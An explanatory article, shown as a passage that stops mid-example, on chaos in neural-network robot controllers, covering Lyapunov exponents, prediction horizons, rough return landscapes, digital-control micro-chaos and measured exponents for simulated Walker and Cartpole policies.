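# Chaotic dynamics in learned robot controllers and whether stability regularisation makes them safer

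## Chaos and stability in a robot's feedback loop

A robot that acts on what it senses forms a feedback loop with its body and surroundings, because each action moves the robot and changes its next sensor readings. In many robots today, a trained neural network chooses the actions. Some of the resulting loops are chaotic, meaning that two runs that begin almost identically grow apart until one no longer helps predict the other. This is a worry when a heavy machine works near people, so researchers have added training terms that favour stable behaviour. Both the worry and the response draw on dynamical systems theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how a state changes over time under a fixed rule.

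### Policy, state and closed loop

The Walker is a simulated two-dimensional robot with a torso and two jointed legs, which researchers use as a standard test of training methods. Its state is the set of numbers that, together with its actions, determines what happens next. *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Young and Pugeault, 2024) lists eighteen of them: the torso's horizontal and vertical position, its angle, the angles of both hips, knees and ankles, and the velocity of each of these nine quantities.

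A policy is the learned function, usually a neural network, that turns what a robot senses into its next action. For the Walker, an action is a set of commands to the joints. If $s_t$ is the state at step $t$, $\pi$ the policy and $a_t$ the action, then $a_t = \pi(s_t)$. The robot's physics, which control engineers call the plant, takes the state and the action and produces the next state, $s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t)$. Quan (2026), in *A Paradigm Transition Bridging Control Theory and Machine Learning*, sets out the same ingredients. Putting the policy inside the physics gives the closed loop:

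$$s_{t+1} = f(s_t, \pi(s_t))$$

Stability is a property of this combined rule. The same network can give a steady gait in one body and an erratic one in a body with heavier feet, so inspecting the network alone is not enough to determine whether the loop is stable. The equation contains no randomness, so in a simulator of this kind the starting state determines the whole run, even when the loop is chaotic.

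A physical robot can rarely measure its full state. The policy for a four-legged robot in *In-between Motion Generation Based Multi-Style Quadruped Robot Locomotion* (2025) receives joint positions and velocities, the body's rate of rotation and the previous action, among other inputs. During simulated training it also receives the body's linear velocity, which is not available to it on the real robot. Every reading also carries some error. A real controller therefore always works from a state slightly different from the true one, so it matters whether small differences grow or shrink, even if nobody pushes the robot.

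Engineers train policies in two main ways. In reinforcement learning, the robot tries actions, usually in simulation, and receives a numerical reward at each step. The training algorithm adjusts the network's weights, written $\theta$, to maximise

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $\gamma$ is a discount factor below 1 that makes early rewards count for more, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over starting states. The designer chooses the reward, and it may leave a good deal open. Young and Pugeault (2026), in *GIFT*, note that the standard reward for a simulated walking humanoid constrains only the height, angle and speed of the torso. The positions of the arms and the timing of the knees can vary so long as the torso does its job. Nor does the sum contain any term for whether neighbouring runs stay together.

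Imitation learning starts from demonstrations, such as recordings of a person steering the robot through a task. In its simplest form, it trains the network to reproduce the demonstrator's action for each recorded observation, without needing a reward. Many systems combine imitation with rewards. The four-legged robot's training combined task rewards with a motion prior, a learned model of natural movement that pulled the policy towards recorded styles of gait.

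### The maximal Lyapunov exponent

Suppose the Walker runs twice with the same policy, and in the second run the torso starts at a very slightly different angle. The maximal Lyapunov exponent, named after the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov, is the average exponential rate at which the two runs separate:

$$\lambda_1 = \lim_{t \to \infty}\; \lim_{\delta_0 \to 0}\; \frac{\ln\left(\delta(t) / \delta_0\right)}{t}$$

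Here $\delta_0$ is the distance between the two starting states, and $\delta(t)$ is the distance between the two runs' states at time $t$. The ratio $\delta(t) / \delta_0$ is the factor by which the initial difference has grown. The natural logarithm, $\ln$, turns repeated multiplication into addition, and dividing by $t$ gives an average rate. The runs diverge if the exponent is positive and converge if it is negative.

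The limit is taken first as the initial difference goes to zero, and then as time goes to infinity. If the order were reversed, any motion confined to a finite region would have an exponent of at most zero, because the distance between two runs could never exceed the size of the region while $t$ kept increasing. The exponent describes how errors grow or shrink while they are too small for the size of the region to restrict them.

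A system with eighteen state variables has eighteen Lyapunov exponents. *Predictability*, a review by Boffetta, Cencini and colleagues, describes them as the rates at which the axes of an ellipsoid grow or shrink as it forms from a tiny sphere of starting states. The largest exponent gets most of the attention because almost any small error has some part along the fastest-growing axis, and that part soon outgrows the rest.

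A Lyapunov exponent is measured per unit of time, which in simulation studies usually means per step. An exponent of 0.16 per step multiplies a small error by about 1.17 at each step and doubles it in a little over four steps. On a robot that acts fifty times a second, the same exponent is 8 per second. Two published exponents are comparable only if their steps are equally long or they have been converted to the same unit of time.

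### Four kinds of long-run behaviour

A closed loop may settle to a point, in which case all its Lyapunov exponents are negative. Quan compares this to a ball in a bowl, which rolls back and forth and comes to rest at the bottom wherever it started. A robot that stands still and returns to the same stance after a nudge behaves this way.

Walking is a repeating cycle, and the largest exponent of a stable cycle is zero in continuous time. If one copy of a robot starts a tenth of a second further along in its stride than another, it stays a tenth of a second ahead, so that difference neither grows nor shrinks. Tedrake (2024), in *Underactuated Robotics*, shows this with a simple oscillator whose trajectories all reach the same orbit without falling into step with one another, so he measures stability by the distance to the nearest point of the orbit. Differences in every other direction die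 away on a stable cycle. *Hamiltonian Chaos* (2025) gives an example from the Lorenz system, three equations that began as a simplified model of convection. For one setting the motion repeats, the largest exponent tends to zero and the other two are negative. Comparing states only once per stride removes the shift in timing, so that all the remaining differences shrink on a stable cycle.

*Universal quantum melting of quasiperiodic attractors in driven-dissipative cavities* (2025) explains how symmetry can produce a separate zero Lyapunov exponent in a physical system far from robotics. The same can happen when a robot walks on a flat floor. If the policy ignores horizontal position, moving the robot's starting point ten centimetres forward moves the whole walk forward by the same distance. A regular gait may therefore have a computed exponent close to zero, and the estimate from a finite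 run can be slightly positive.

Chaos is bounded motion in which nearby trajectories separate exponentially. The largest Lyapunov exponent is positive, but the trajectories keep folding back within a limited region without exactly repeating. Unbounded divergence also has a positive largest exponent, so Young and Pugeault's 2024 paper distinguishes the two by the sum of all the exponents, which gives the rate at which a small volume of starting states grows. When the largest exponent is positive, the paper classes the system as chaotic if the sum is negative and unstable if the sum is positive. This is a useful screen, but a negative sum doesn't prove that motion is bounded, because a system that stretches in one direction while shrinking faster in another may still run off to infinity. In a walking robot, the floor and joint limits do most to keep the posture bounded, while the distance travelled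 is meant to grow without limit.

Falling over is a different thing from unbounded divergence. A robot that has fallen and lies still has settled to a point.

Machines with no policy can show several of these behaviours. In the early 1990s Tad McGeer built unpowered walkers that descended a shallow slope in a steady gait, as gravity replaced the energy lost at each footfall. According to *Universal Dynamics of Damped-Driven Systems* (2022), Goswami and colleagues were the first to connect such gaits with chaos theory, in 1996, after finding that the gait pattern doubles as conditions change. Kurz and Stergiou (2007), in *Do horizontal propulsive forces influence the nonlinear structure of locomotion?*, give figures for a simulated walker made of two straight legs hinged at the hip. On the gentlest slopes every step takes the same time. As the ramp steepens, the walker alternates between two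 step times, then cycles through four, and between 0.01839 and 0.0189 radians, a band only about three hundredths of a degree wide, the gait is chaotic. Above 0.019 radians it has no stable gait. The model can still walk within the chaotic band, where Kurz and Stergiou set their ramp at 0.0185 radians and analysed runs of 3,000 footfalls.

### The prediction horizon

A positive exponent limits how far ahead anyone can predict the robot's motion from an imperfect measurement. While an error is small it grows roughly as

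$$\delta(t) \approx \delta_0\, e^{\lambda_1 t}$$

where $\delta_0$ is the initial error. Let $\Delta$ be the tolerance, the largest error that is still acceptable. Setting $\delta(t)$ equal to $\Delta$, dividing by $\delta_0$ and taking logarithms gives the prediction horizon:

$$t = \frac{\ln(\Delta / \delta_0)}{\lambda_1}$$

With an exponent of 0.16 per step, close to a value that Young and Pugeault measured for one trained Walker policy, an initial error of 0.0001 reaches a tolerance of 1 in about 58 steps. This is the natural logarithm of the required 10,000-fold growth, about 9.21, divided by 0.16.

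Using sensors that reduce the initial error by a further factor of a thousand, to 0.0000001, extends the horizon only from 58 steps to 101. Halving the exponent while keeping the original sensors extends it to 115 steps. Boffetta and colleagues likewise conclude from the formula that the exponent largely determines the horizon, while measurement error and tolerance have a weak effect. This is one reason why researchers who want predictable robots try to change the closed loop itself.

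The error cannot grow exponentially for long. The formula assumes an error so small that doubling it would double its consequences, which stops being true as the two runs draw apart. There is also a limit to how different two postures of the same robot can be. Once the runs are as far apart as two unrelated moments of the same motion, the distance between them fluctuates but no longer grows overall. *Prediction Errors and Local Lyapunov Exponents* includes this limit in its model of error growth, and treats the typical distance between unrelated states as the point where predictability is gone.

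Error growth usually slows before errors reach the ceiling. *An extension of the Lyapunov analysis for the predictability problem* replaces the single exponent with a growth rate that depends on the size of the error. Boffetta and colleagues expect this rate to fall as errors get larger, which makes the true horizon longer than the simple formula gives, sometimes much longer. They point to the atmosphere, where small convective motions produce a large exponent, yet forecasts of large-scale weather hold for about ten days. Likewise, predictions of a robot's exact ankle angle might fail long before predictions of its torso position. In the worked example, a tolerance of 1 is large for quantities in metres and radians, so 58 steps is a rough estimate, more likely too short than too long.

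The Lyapunov exponent is also an average. The rate of separation varies along a trajectory, and some starting states lose predictability much sooner than others. For the Lorenz system at a setting where errors grow fairly evenly, Boffetta and colleagues report an exponent of 0.90 and a mean predictability horizon of 10.8 time units, with a standard deviation of about 1.8. At another setting, where errors grow in bursts, the exponent is 1.18 and the mean horizon is 8.2, with a standard deviation of about 4.4. The exponents don't show how much wider the spread is in the second case. For a robot near people, the unusually short horizons may matter most.

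### Penalties for instability

Stability regularisation is any term added to training that favours stable behaviour. A divergence penalty discourages the separation of nearby closed-loop trajectories, which is roughly what the Lyapunov exponent measures. A smoothness penalty discourages abrupt changes in action, either from one moment to the next or between similar states, and affects the exponent only indirectly, if at all.

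A lower exponent does not necessarily mean less harm. Safety depends on staying in the safe set, the states in which no unacceptable harm occurs, and the exponent's definition makes no reference to that set. The simulated walker on its ramp has a positive exponent but stays on its feet for thousands of steps. Tedrake describes a similar two-legged model with a stable cycle, but its basin of attraction (the set of starting states that lead back to the cycle) is so narrow that the gait is hard to reproduce on a physical machine. A robot can also walk smoothly off a ledge, and an arm that reliably returns to the same path after every disturbance can hit a person standing in that path.

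## When sensitivity to small errors is dangerous in theory

Convergence and safety are separate properties, as systems with one state variable and a one-line update rule can show. In the examples below, $x_t$ is the state of the whole closed loop at step $t$, and the safe set is a range of values of $x$.

A robot can be inside the safe set and still be certain to leave it, like a walker that has tipped too far to recover but has not yet hit the floor. Engineers therefore look for an invariant region, a part of the safe set that the closed-loop system never leaves once it is inside.

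### Three one-line systems

The logistic map, with its parameter set to 4, is a standard example of chaos:

$$x_{t+1} = 4x_t(1 - x_t)$$

For any $x$ between 0 and 1, the product $x(1-x)$ lies between 0 and 1/4, so the next value, $4x(1-x)$, lies between 0 and 1. The Lyapunov exponent is $\ln 2$, about 0.69 per step. A small error doubles at each step on average, and an error of one millionth grows to the size of the whole interval in about 20 steps. The system is chaotic, but it stays safe for ever if every value from 0 to 1 is safe.

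The logistic map with its parameter set to 4 has no margin for error at the upper end of the interval from 0 to 1. From 0.5 the next value is exactly 1, and a push of 0.01 then moves the state to 1.01, after which it diverges to minus infinity. Lowering the parameter to 3.9 creates a margin, because the map can no longer produce a value above 0.975. The motion is still chaotic, but a state that starts in the middle of the interval stays inside it even with a push of 0.01 at every step.

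The second system converges:

$$x_{t+1} = c + 0.5(x_t - c)$$

The distance to $c$ halves at each step, so the exponent is $-\ln 2$, the same size as before but with the opposite sign. Suppose that values below 1 are safe and $c$ is 1.5. A run from 0 goes to 0.75, then to 1.125, and stays above 1 from then on. Every run ends up at unsafe values, whatever its starting state, and faster convergence would only get it there sooner.

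The third system also has an exponent of $-\ln 2$, measured at zero:

$$x_{t+1} = 0.5x_t + x_t^3$$

Close to zero, the cubic term is negligible and errors halve at each step. Farther out, the cubic term dominates. The fixed points are zero and $\pm\sqrt{0.5}$, about $\pm 0.707$, and the outer two bound zero's basin of attraction. A run that starts at 0.70 returns to zero, but one that starts at 0.72 grows to 0.73, 0.76, 0.82, 0.96, 1.38, 3.30 and then 37.

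The exponent at zero gives the rate at which tiny errors die out, but not the distance to the edge of the basin. Multiplying the cubic term by 100 makes the basin ten times narrower and leaves the exponent unchanged. The width of the basin is more useful for a robot that someone may bump into.

The runs from 0.70 and 0.72 also end up completely different, although neither is chaotic. This kind of sensitivity exists only near the edge of a basin. Finding that one small change in the starting posture leads to a fall therefore doesn't show that the robot is chaotic.

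### When chaos raises the risk

Chaos becomes dangerous when the chaotic region includes unsafe states. Suppose that values above 0.9 are harmful in the first system. Almost every run eventually visits every part of the interval, so it will cross 0.9. Nobody can predict far ahead when this will happen, but how often it happens can be estimated. *On Distributional Reinforcement Learning in Chaotic Dynamical Systems* (Rudd-Jones, Musolesi and Pérez-Ortiz, 2026) uses the logistic map to show that runs that start close together soon become unrelated, while the share of time spent in each part of the interval settles to a fixed distribution. At a parameter of 4, the density of this distribution is $1/(\pi\sqrt{x(1-x)})$, which puts the state above 0.9 about 20 per cent of the time.

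In *GIFT*, Young and Pugeault report that a simulated humanoid often fell under a policy trained with Soft Actor-Critic, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. They attribute the falls to unstable dynamics. A more stable policy stayed upright from the same start, but it had also received extra training, so stability may not explain the whole difference.

A safeguard can also fail because it depends on a forecast longer than the prediction horizon. In the earlier example, with an exponent of 0.16 and an initial error of 0.0001, the horizon was 58 steps, or a little over a second for a robot that acts fifty times a second. That is enough time for a safeguard to predict and prevent a collision if the robot can brake within half a second, but not if the robot is a heavy machine that needs two seconds to stop.

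Rudd-Jones and colleagues set the limit of useful prediction at the Lyapunov time, which is one divided by the Lyapunov exponent, and describe predictions beyond it as effectively meaningless. At an exponent of 0.16, the limit is about six steps. This limit is too strict for a robot with good sensors, because an error grows only about 2.7-fold in one Lyapunov time. Some safeguards, such as filters that check each action against the safe set, don't need a long forecast.

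Chaos also makes tests hard to repeat. Young and Pugeault's 2024 paper points out that a chaotic trajectory can be repeated only from exactly the same starting state. In one of their Walker simulations, changing the torso's angle by 0.0005 degrees produced a clearly different run after about 50 steps. Engineers cannot set up a physical robot that precisely, so after a near miss they cannot replay the event on the machine to find the cause or confirm a repair. They have to rely on statistics instead. If 3,000 independent runs pass without a fall, they can be 95 per cent confident that the robot falls in fewer than about one run in 1,000.

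### What makes a learned loop chaotic

Chaos requires something that magnifies small differences and something that keeps the motion bounded. Almost any robot's motion is already bounded, so the causes worth looking for are those that magnify small differences.

The policy may be one source of the chaos. When Young and Pugeault replaced the trained policy with one that took no actions, the Lyapunov exponent was zero in every task they simulated. They conclude that trained policies directly influence stability. The comparison is weak for walking robots, because a Walker that takes no actions collapses and lies on the floor. The unpowered walker on its ramp can be chaotic without any policy, so the body and the ground must contribute too.

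Contact with the ground magnifies differences because the floor pushes on a foot only while they touch. If a foot is a millimetre lower in one run than in another, it lands slightly earlier. For that moment the floor exerts a large force on one robot and none on the other, so the two then move at different speeds. At the edge of a step, the same millimetre may determine whether the foot clears the edge or catches on it.

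High gain, meaning a strong response to what the controller senses, is another cause. *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization* (Wang, Herbert and Gao, 2023) rewrites the logistic map as a control problem with physics $s_{t+1} = (1 - s_t)a_t$ and policy $a_t = \theta s_t$, where $\theta$ is the gain. At a gain of 2.5, the state settles at 0.6. With the same physics but a gain above 3, the loop overcorrects and the state alternates between a high and a low value. As the gain rises further, the cycle repeatedly doubles in length, and chaos begins at about 3.57. (The paper puts the onset at 3.3, where the map still alternates between two values.)

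Delay lowers the gain at which a controller becomes unstable. If a controller corrects a fraction $K$ (the gain) of the position error at each step, then $x_{t+1} = x_t - Kx_t$, and the error dies out for any $K$ between 0 and 2. If the controller acts on a reading one step old, the rule becomes $x_{t+1} = x_t - Kx_{t-1}$, and $K$ has to be below 1. Digital control always involves some delay of this kind, because the computer holds each command until the next reading. *Transition from stable orbit to chaotic dynamics in hybrid systems* (2009) describes an example in which sampling turns a stable cycle abruptly into chaos. For short sampling intervals, the size of the chaotic region is proportional to the interval.

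The reward also matters. In *GIFT*, Young and Pugeault argue that a policy produces converging behaviour only if the reward constrains every dimension of the state. Their 2024 results partly support this. Two of the three algorithms they tested gave negative exponents on simple tasks that reward holding a fixed position, and positive exponents on walking and running. The third, Dreamer V3, gave positive exponents even on the simple tasks, so the reward cannot be the whole explanation.

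Freedom of movement alone doesn't make errors grow. For example, a small difference in a robot's horizontal position on a flat floor persists without growing. But a free arm or knee can become a source of chaos if contact or high gain magnifies differences in its motion and nothing in training discourages this.

### How divergence makes the return rough

Chaos also affects training because it affects the return, the discounted sum of rewards that the algorithm tries to maximise. Wang and colleagues asked how much the return can change when the starting state or the policy changes slightly.

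Let two runs under the same policy start a distance $\delta$ apart. While they are close, their states at step $t$ differ by about $\delta e^{\lambda_1 t}$. If the reward changes only gradually with the state, the two rewards differ by at most some constant $K$ times that. The return multiplies the reward at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$, which is the same as $e^{t \ln \gamma}$. Step $t$ therefore adds at most about

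$$K\,\delta\, e^{(\lambda_1 + \ln \gamma)\,t}$$

to the difference between the two returns. Divergence enlarges this term at the rate $\lambda_1$, and discounting shrinks it at the rate $-\ln \gamma$.

If $\lambda_1$ is below $-\ln \gamma$, the terms shrink towards zero and their sum is a fixed multiple of $\delta$. The return then has a finite Lipschitz constant, which is the largest factor by which a function can magnify a difference between two inputs. The theorem guarantees a return that is smooth in this sense.

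If $\lambda_1$ is above $-\ln \gamma$, the terms grow until the runs are as far apart as they can get, at about step $T = \ln(1/\delta)/\lambda_1$. The rewards that remain carry a weight proportional to $\gamma^T$, which equals $\delta$ raised to the power $-\ln\gamma/\lambda_1$. The guarantee weakens to

$$|\Delta J| \le C\,\delta^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{-\ln \gamma}{\lambda_1}$$

where $\Delta J$ is the difference in return, $C$ is a constant and $\alpha$ is called the Hölder exponent. At $\alpha = 1$ this is the smooth case again. Below 1, the return may be fractal, with new peaks and dips at every magnification. Wang and colleagues prove the same bound for small changes to the policy's weights.

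Young and Pugeault trained their policies with a discount factor of 0.99, for which $-\ln \gamma$ is about 0.01. A Lyapunov exponent of 0.16 is sixteen times this threshold and gives a Hölder exponent of about 0.06. The bound on the change in return for a starting difference of 0.0001 is then 56 per cent of the bound for a difference of 1, compared with 0.01 per cent in the smooth case. Halving the bound requires a starting difference about 62,000 times smaller.

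The 58-step prediction horizon for an error of 0.0001 gives an intuitive reason. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward 58 steps away keeps 0.56 of its value, so more than half of the weight in the return falls on rewards that arrive after the two runs no longer resemble each other. A discount factor below about 0.85 would restore the guarantee, but few people would want to train a robot that way, because at fifty actions a second, a reward half a second away would count for less than 2 per cent of its value.

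The theorem limits how rough the return can be, but does not prove that any particular return is rough. Wang and colleagues note that a constant reward gives a smooth return however chaotic the motion is. They also construct a non-chaotic system that reaches the limit, in which a policy with a gain above 1 pushes the state away from zero until it stops at 1. The threshold depends on how fast trajectories diverge, so a weakly chaotic loop with a Lyapunov exponent of 0.005 would have a smooth return at a discount factor of 0.99.

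One way to test for roughness in simulated robots is to sample policies around a randomly initialised network and measure how the variance of the return changes with the spread of the samples. On a logarithmic plot, a smooth return gives a slope of about 2, and a rough one gives a slope of about twice its Hölder exponent. With a discount factor of 0.9, the slope was 1.98 for an inverted pendulum, 0.86 for the acrobot (a chaotic two-link pendulum) and 0.50 for a one-legged hopper. These networks were untrained, so the results describe the landscape where training begins, and a finished policy may sit somewhere smoother or rougher. *Improving Value Estimation Critically Enhances Vanilla Policy Gradient* (2025) plots similar landscapes for several tasks in MuJoCo, a widely used physics simulator.

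The return over a finite run is smooth whenever the physics is differentiable, but this helps little in practice because the slope can be extremely steep. With a Lyapunov exponent of 0.16, it could reach about $10^{65}$ over 1,000 steps.

Many training algorithms estimate the slope of the return and adjust the network's weights to increase it. On a fractal landscape there is no slope to estimate, and a tiny update can make the policy much better or much worse. Yet training often succeeds. For example, the Dreamer V3 policy with a Lyapunov exponent of about 0.16 earned an average reward of 949 out of a possible 1,000.

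Policy gradient methods add random noise to the policy's actions during training in order to explore, so they work with a return averaged over many nearby actions. In *Mollification Effects of Policy Gradient Methods*, Wang, Herbert and Gao (2024) show that this averaging smooths out fine peaks and dips exactly as heat spreads through a material, with the variance of the noise corresponding to time. Too little noise leaves the landscape rough, but too much flattens narrow peaks, including the best policy if its basin of attraction is very small. They say this is why these methods struggle with quadrotors. *On the continuity and smoothness of the value function in reinforcement learning* (2024) similarly shows that a slight disturbance of the system can make a non-differentiable return differentiable.

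Rudd-Jones and colleagues recommend learning the whole distribution of returns instead of the average. They prove that this distribution changes smoothly with the state if the probabilities of the next state also change smoothly enough. Noise can provide that smoothness in practice, but they acknowledge that a fully observed, deterministic chaotic loop does not meet the condition.

A smooth average is of limited help in safety testing because an accident happens in a single run. If the return were smooth, an engineer could test 1,000 evenly spaced starting angles and tightly bound the return at any angle in between. With a Hölder exponent of 0.06, the return halfway between two tested angles could still differ from the return at either one by about 60 per cent of the maximum difference the bound allows across the whole range. Return is also a crude measure of harm, since a slow walk and a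 fall both lower it.

### Chaos too small to matter

Engineers who work on digitally controlled machines have long known a form of chaos that often does no damage. Haller and Stépán (1996), in *Micro-Chaos in Digital Control*, analyse a machine-tool part that has to slide slowly at a steady speed. Friction on the part falls as it speeds up, so any excess speed grows. A motor opposes the excess with more than enough force, and with perfect control the excess would vanish. The computer, however, reads the speed only at intervals, and only in whole multiples of a smallest unit. Measured in those units, the excess follows

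$$x_{t+1} = a x_t - b\,\mathrm{Int}(x_t)$$

where $\mathrm{Int}$ drops the fraction, $a$ is the growth in one sampling interval and $b$ is the strength of the correction.

If $a = 1.2$ and $b = 0.5$, an excess of 0.5 grows to 0.6, 0.72, 0.86 and 1.04, because the controller reads any excess below 1 as zero and does nothing. It reads 1.04 as 1 and responds, and the excess drops to 0.74. The excess then keeps varying between 0.7 and 1.2 units forever. Haller and Stépán prove that any two different starts, however close, will at some point be at least $b/(a+1)$ apart, which is 0.23 units here.

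The exponent of this map is $\ln a$, or 0.18 per step in the example, slightly higher than that of the walking policy. A sensor with units ten times finer makes the vibration ten times smaller but doesn't change the exponent, so judging the machine by its exponent would miss the improvement.

Csernák and Stépán (2011), in *Sampling and round-off, as sources of chaos in PD-controlled systems*, find similar behaviour in a pendulum balanced upright by a controller that responds to its angle and rate of turning. The oscillations are usually very small. They also find that several separate chaotic regions can exist, some rather far from upright.

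Gyebrószki, Csernák and Budai (2014) weaken the case for calling such chaos harmless. They point out in *Experimental investigation of micro-chaos* that a chaotic region can be negligibly small and still lie far from the target. The machine then trembles slightly around the wrong position, and the basin it starts in determines which region it ends up in. The paper's estimate of the largest possible error grows without limit as the control gain falls towards the minimum that holds the pendulum up.

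They also built the pendulum, from an aluminium rod and a motor with a sensor that divides a full turn into 2,000 steps. The measurements broadly agreed with simulation, but a statistical analysis of the recordings did not confirm chaos, possibly because of processing delay in the device. Csernák (2016) also notes that dry friction made the sliding block's chaos temporary rather than permanent. The mathematical case for these small vibrations is therefore stronger than the experimental one. *Micro chaotic behavior of digitally controlled machines* recommends that designers estimate the range of vibration amplitudes in advance, which is more directly relevant to harm than the exponent is.

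### Chaos put to use

In *Self-organized adaptation of a simple neural circuit enables complex robot behaviour*, Steingrube, Timme and colleagues (2011) deliberately controlled a six-legged robot with a circuit of two artificial neurons that is chaotic unless controlled. A chaotic system contains many repeating cycles that it never settles into, because they are unstable. The controller compares the circuit's present output with its output $p$ steps earlier and feeds back the difference, which stabilises a cycle of length $p$. Each cycle produces a gait. A length of 4 gives a fast walk with three legs on the ground at a time, and lengths of 8 and 9 give a slow wave of steps.

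In *Self-organized adaptation of simple neural circuits enables complex robot behavior*, a legged robot stops stabilising its neural circuit when a leg steps into a hole and loses contact with the ground. The legs then move chaotically until the trapped one finds a foothold. With a periodic gait, the leg repeated the same movement and stayed in the hole. The paper's supplement has picture sequences of two successful searches, which took roughly 10 and 14 seconds.

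The demonstration shows that irregular movement can be useful, but it is weaker evidence for chaos in particular. It compared chaotic movement with a periodic gait, and random movements might also have freed the leg. The risk was also low, since the robot weighs 4.2 kilograms and used chaos only when a sensor triggered it. *Multiple chaotic central pattern generators for locomotion generation and leg damage compensation*, a later paper by some of the same researchers (Ren, Chen and colleagues), reports that control by a single chaotic circuit fails when a leg breaks, and the robot drifts permanently off its intended path.

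Chaos can also help a robot choose between strategies. *UF-RNN* (2025) describes a door-opening robot whose network predicts possible futures before it acts. Sensitivity in the network's internal state peaked at the stages where the robot had to choose how to open the door. A comparison network trained with noise had similar peaks, but its uncertainty did not feed into its choice of action in the same way. These measurements describe the network's internal predictions, so they do not establish whether the robot's physical motion was chaotic.

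*Bellman Meets Lyapunov* (Shah, Chung and colleagues, 2026) goes further and rewards instability. It uses open-loop exponents, which measure how fast errors would grow if the policy did not react to them. A robot standing upright has a large positive open-loop exponent because it would topple without correction, but its closed loop can still be stable because the policy corrects it. With the sum of the positive open-loop exponents as the only reward, four simulated systems, from a pole on a cart to a gibbon-like figure, swung themselves up and stayed within about 2 per cent of full height. With an added reward for forward speed, a simulated walker ran upright at 4.5 metres per second, whereas it scooted along the ground almost as fast when speed was the only reward.

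The same reward also favoured motion that would be undesirable around people. Some of the pendulum systems spun their joints freely and the hopper thrashed about, because both motions have large open-loop exponents. Shah and colleagues stopped this by adding damping to the simulated joints, and they describe fixing it through the reward itself as an open problem.

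## Chaos measured in simulated walking robots

A 2024 study by Young and Pugeault provides the most direct evidence that ordinary training produces chaotic robots. They trained policies on seven tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard collection of simulated control problems, and estimated the Lyapunov exponents of each closed loop.

Three of the tasks have four state variables. In Pointmass the policy steers a point to a target, in Cartpole Balance it keeps a pole upright on a moving cart, and in Cartpole Swingup it must first swing the pole up. The other four tasks have eighteen state variables. In three of them the Walker has to stand, walk or run, and in the fourth the Cheetah, a flat robot with one front and one back leg, has to run.

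Young and Pugeault trained policies with three algorithms. Soft Actor-Critic (SAC) and TD3 learn from stored experience, while Dreamer V3 learns a model of the task and trains its policy on runs that the model predicts. Training with three random seeds for each combination of task and algorithm produced 63 policies. Policies from all three algorithms were competent, earning far more reward than a controller that took no actions.

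### How to estimate the exponents

The exponent is defined for infinitely small differences and infinitely long runs, which no simulator can provide. Young and Pugeault used a method that Giancarlo Benettin and colleagues published in 1980.

1. Take a starting state and make one copy for each state variable, changing that variable by 0.0001. The Walker needs eighteen copies.
2. Run the original and all the copies for ten steps under the same policy.
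3. Subtract the original's state from each copy's state. The result is a set of displacements, most of which have grown and turned towards the fastest-growing direction.
4. Make the displacements perpendicular again. The Gram–Schmidt procedure does this by taking them in order and removing from each one whatever lies along those before it. Without this step, every copy would end up measuring the largest exponent.
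5. Record the length of each displacement, shrink or stretch it back to 0.0001, and place the copies around the original's new state.
6. Repeat from step 2 until the original has run for 1,000 steps, which takes 100 rounds.

If $r_{i,k}$ is the length of displacement $i$ at the end of round $k$, before rescaling, the corresponding exponent is

$$\lambda_i \approx \frac{1}{1000}\sum_{k=1}^{100} \ln\frac{r_{i,k}}{0.0001}$$

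The rescaling is essential because it keeps the displacement small. At an exponent of 0.16, ten steps enlarge a displacement from 0.0001 to only about 0.0005. Without rescaling, the displacement would reach 1 after 58 steps and soon stop growing. If it stayed near 1 until the end, the estimate over 1,000 steps would be about 0.009, far below the true value of 0.16.

Young and Pugeault repeated the calculation from 20 starting states and took the interquartile mean, the average of the middle half. This makes the estimate steadier but leaves out the five starting states with the fastest error growth, which a safety engineer would most want to know about. They also varied the number of rounds from 1 to 100 and the number of starting states from 1 to 20, and found that the estimates had settled by the top of each range. Neither range goes beyond the settings they used, so the check provides little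 evidence about longer runs.

The 100 rounds cover the whole run, so the exponents include the start, before the robot has settled into a steady gait. *Slow Transition to Low-Dimensional Chaos in Heavy-Tailed Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) begins a similar calculation for neural networks only after a short warm-up, which keeps start-up effects out of the average.

A run of 1,000 steps is also too short to distinguish a very small positive exponent from zero. A gap that widens by the same amount at each step grows linearly rather than exponentially, but it can still grow 1,000-fold over the run. The formula then gives $\ln(1000)/1000$, or about 0.007, so estimates of that size are weak evidence of chaos.

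### Stable carts and chaotic walkers

The largest exponent was negative only for SAC and TD3 on the three simple tasks. Every other combination, including Dreamer V3 on the simple tasks, had a positive largest exponent and a negative sum, which Young and Pugeault class as chaos. Dreamer V3's averages are below, with doubling times calculated from the exponents.

| Task | Reward (maximum 1,000) | Largest exponent per step | Steps for an error to double |
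|---|---|---|---|
| Pointmass | 870 | 0.033 | 21 |
| Cartpole Balance | 979 | 0.025 | 28 |
| Cartpole Swingup | 781 | 0.015 | 47 |
| Walker Stand | 973 | 0.169 | 4 |
| Walker Walk | 949 | 0.161 | 4 |
| Walker Run | 646 | 0.135 | 5 |
| Cheetah Run | 738 | 0.034 | 21 |

The number of state variables alone does not explain the pattern, since the Cheetah's exponent is almost the same as Pointmass's. Oddly, the highest exponent is for standing, which a robot could do by holding one posture. The Dreamer V3 policy earned 973 out of 1,000 on this task without settling into one. On Cartpole Balance, the cart and pole also kept circling within a small region where the reward was high.

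One possible reason is that Dreamer V3 represents what it observes partly with 32 variables that each take one of 32 values. A tiny change in the robot's state can therefore switch a variable to another value and make the response jump. Rounding has a similar effect in the digital controllers that Haller and Stépán analysed. Young and Pugeault did not test this explanation.

Shifting the torso's angle by 0.0005 degrees changed the run of the Walker controlled by an SAC policy. The policy and simulator were both deterministic, but the rewards diverged after about 50 steps and the total reward per run varied considerably.

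This growth is faster than the average exponent would suggest. A difference of 0.0005 degrees has to grow at about 0.19 per step to reach 6 degrees within 50 steps. In *GIFT*, Young and Pugeault report an average exponent of only 0.066 for SAC policies on the same task. At that rate, the same growth would take about 140 steps. The comparison is rough because the policies and simulator versions were different. But errors may well grow fastest before the robot settles into a regular gait, in which case a prediction horizon based on the average would be too long at the start of a run.

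The label "chaotic" needs some care as well, because a negative sum of exponents does not prove that the motion is bounded. A simple counterexample has two state variables:

$$x_{t+1} = 2x_t, \qquad y_{t+1} = 0.25y_t$$

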